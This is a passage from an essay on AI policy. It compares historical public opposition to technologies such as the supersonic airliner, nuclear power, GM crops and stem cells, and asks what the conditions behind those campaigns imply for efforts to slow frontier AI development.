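| Condition | Airliner | Nuclear power | GM crops | Stem cells | Virus experiments | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on public money | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Few developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
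| Visible harm | Yes | After accidents | No | Depends on moral views | Partly | Partly |
| Substitutes available | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Weak commercial returns | Yes | Increasingly | Only in Europe | At first | Yes | No |

Opponents could most easily stop projects that relied on public money. Congress ended the airliner with a budget vote, but it can't use one to stop a company that raises tens of billions of dollars from investors. Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI, because opponents raised the cost of private projects through permits and delays. Local opponents of data centres have used similar methods.

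Frontier AI developers are easier to regulate because there are few of them. But the stem cell case suggests that the richest institutions are the best at getting around restrictions. If the US government limited compute only through its research grants, university groups would probably suffer much more than OpenAI or Google.

Visible harm seems helpful to campaigners but not essential. Residents of Oklahoma City could hear the sonic booms. European shoppers rejected GM food because they distrusted the companies and regulators, even without evidence that the approved products had made anyone ill. Many Americans already distrust AI companies, and the attack on Hugging Face was visible, but nobody can safely demonstrate a catastrophe in advance.

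Refusing a technology is easier when good substitutes exist. Airlines could keep flying ordinary jets, and supermarkets could sell ordinary tomatoes. If developers paused frontier training, customers could likewise keep using today's models. That makes slowing development easier to accept than a ban, although businesses would still be tempted to use a better model from a foreign rival.

Commercial returns are the biggest difference. The American airliner never carried a paying passenger, while Anthropic already takes in tens of billions of dollars a year.

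### The problem with famous successes

These five cases are well known partly because opponents had some success. Looking only at successes can make a common condition seem like a cause. Suppose campaigners opposed 100 technologies and slowed five, all with few developers. If 50 of the other 95 also had few developers, then campaigners slowed only 5 of the 55 technologies with few developers, or about 9 percent.

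Public pressure failed to hold back in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which faced religious objections, as stem cell research did. Since the 1970s the US government has funded hardly any research on human embryos outside the womb, but patients paid for treatment, private clinics spread, and IVF now accounts for more than 2 percent of American births. The comparison with stem cells suggests that cutting off public research money works poorly once people will pay for the product, as they will for AI.

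Weak returns may also result from public pressure. GM crops earned little in Europe because supermarkets refused them, and nuclear plants became less profitable partly because of delays. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by starting with technologies that faced organised opposition in a given year, recording their finances and number of developers at the time, and then checking which ones slowed.

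### Is AI too profitable and strategic to slow?

These precedents may apply to AI even though it makes so much money and matters so much to national power, because people once spoke of several earlier technologies in the same way. American officials feared that British, French or Soviet aircraft would dominate the supersonic market. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it ended up with just over 100.

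A technology's strategic importance depends partly on what people believe about their rivals. By 1969, one of Nixon's own panels had concluded that the threat from Concorde wasn't materialising. Fear of Chinese AI could fade in the same way if Chinese developers fell behind or agreed to limits that others could check. It could also grow, and Chinese AI companies are much stronger competitors today than Concorde ever was.

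The reply is weaker on profit. Supersonic airliners and the thousand reactors were only expected to earn large returns, while AI companies already have large sales. Investors may still be wrong about future profits, as many utilities were about nuclear power. If AI revenue disappointed them, public opposition could have much more effect, because executives would have less reason to fight for each data centre or model.

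GM crops are the best evidence that the public can slow a profitable technology, because opposition slowed them in Europe while farmers elsewhere were buying huge quantities of the seeds. But that slowdown depended on shoppers who gained little from the crops, whereas the businesses that buy most AI services expect to gain a great deal. It was also limited to Europe, and a slowdown of AI in one region would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.
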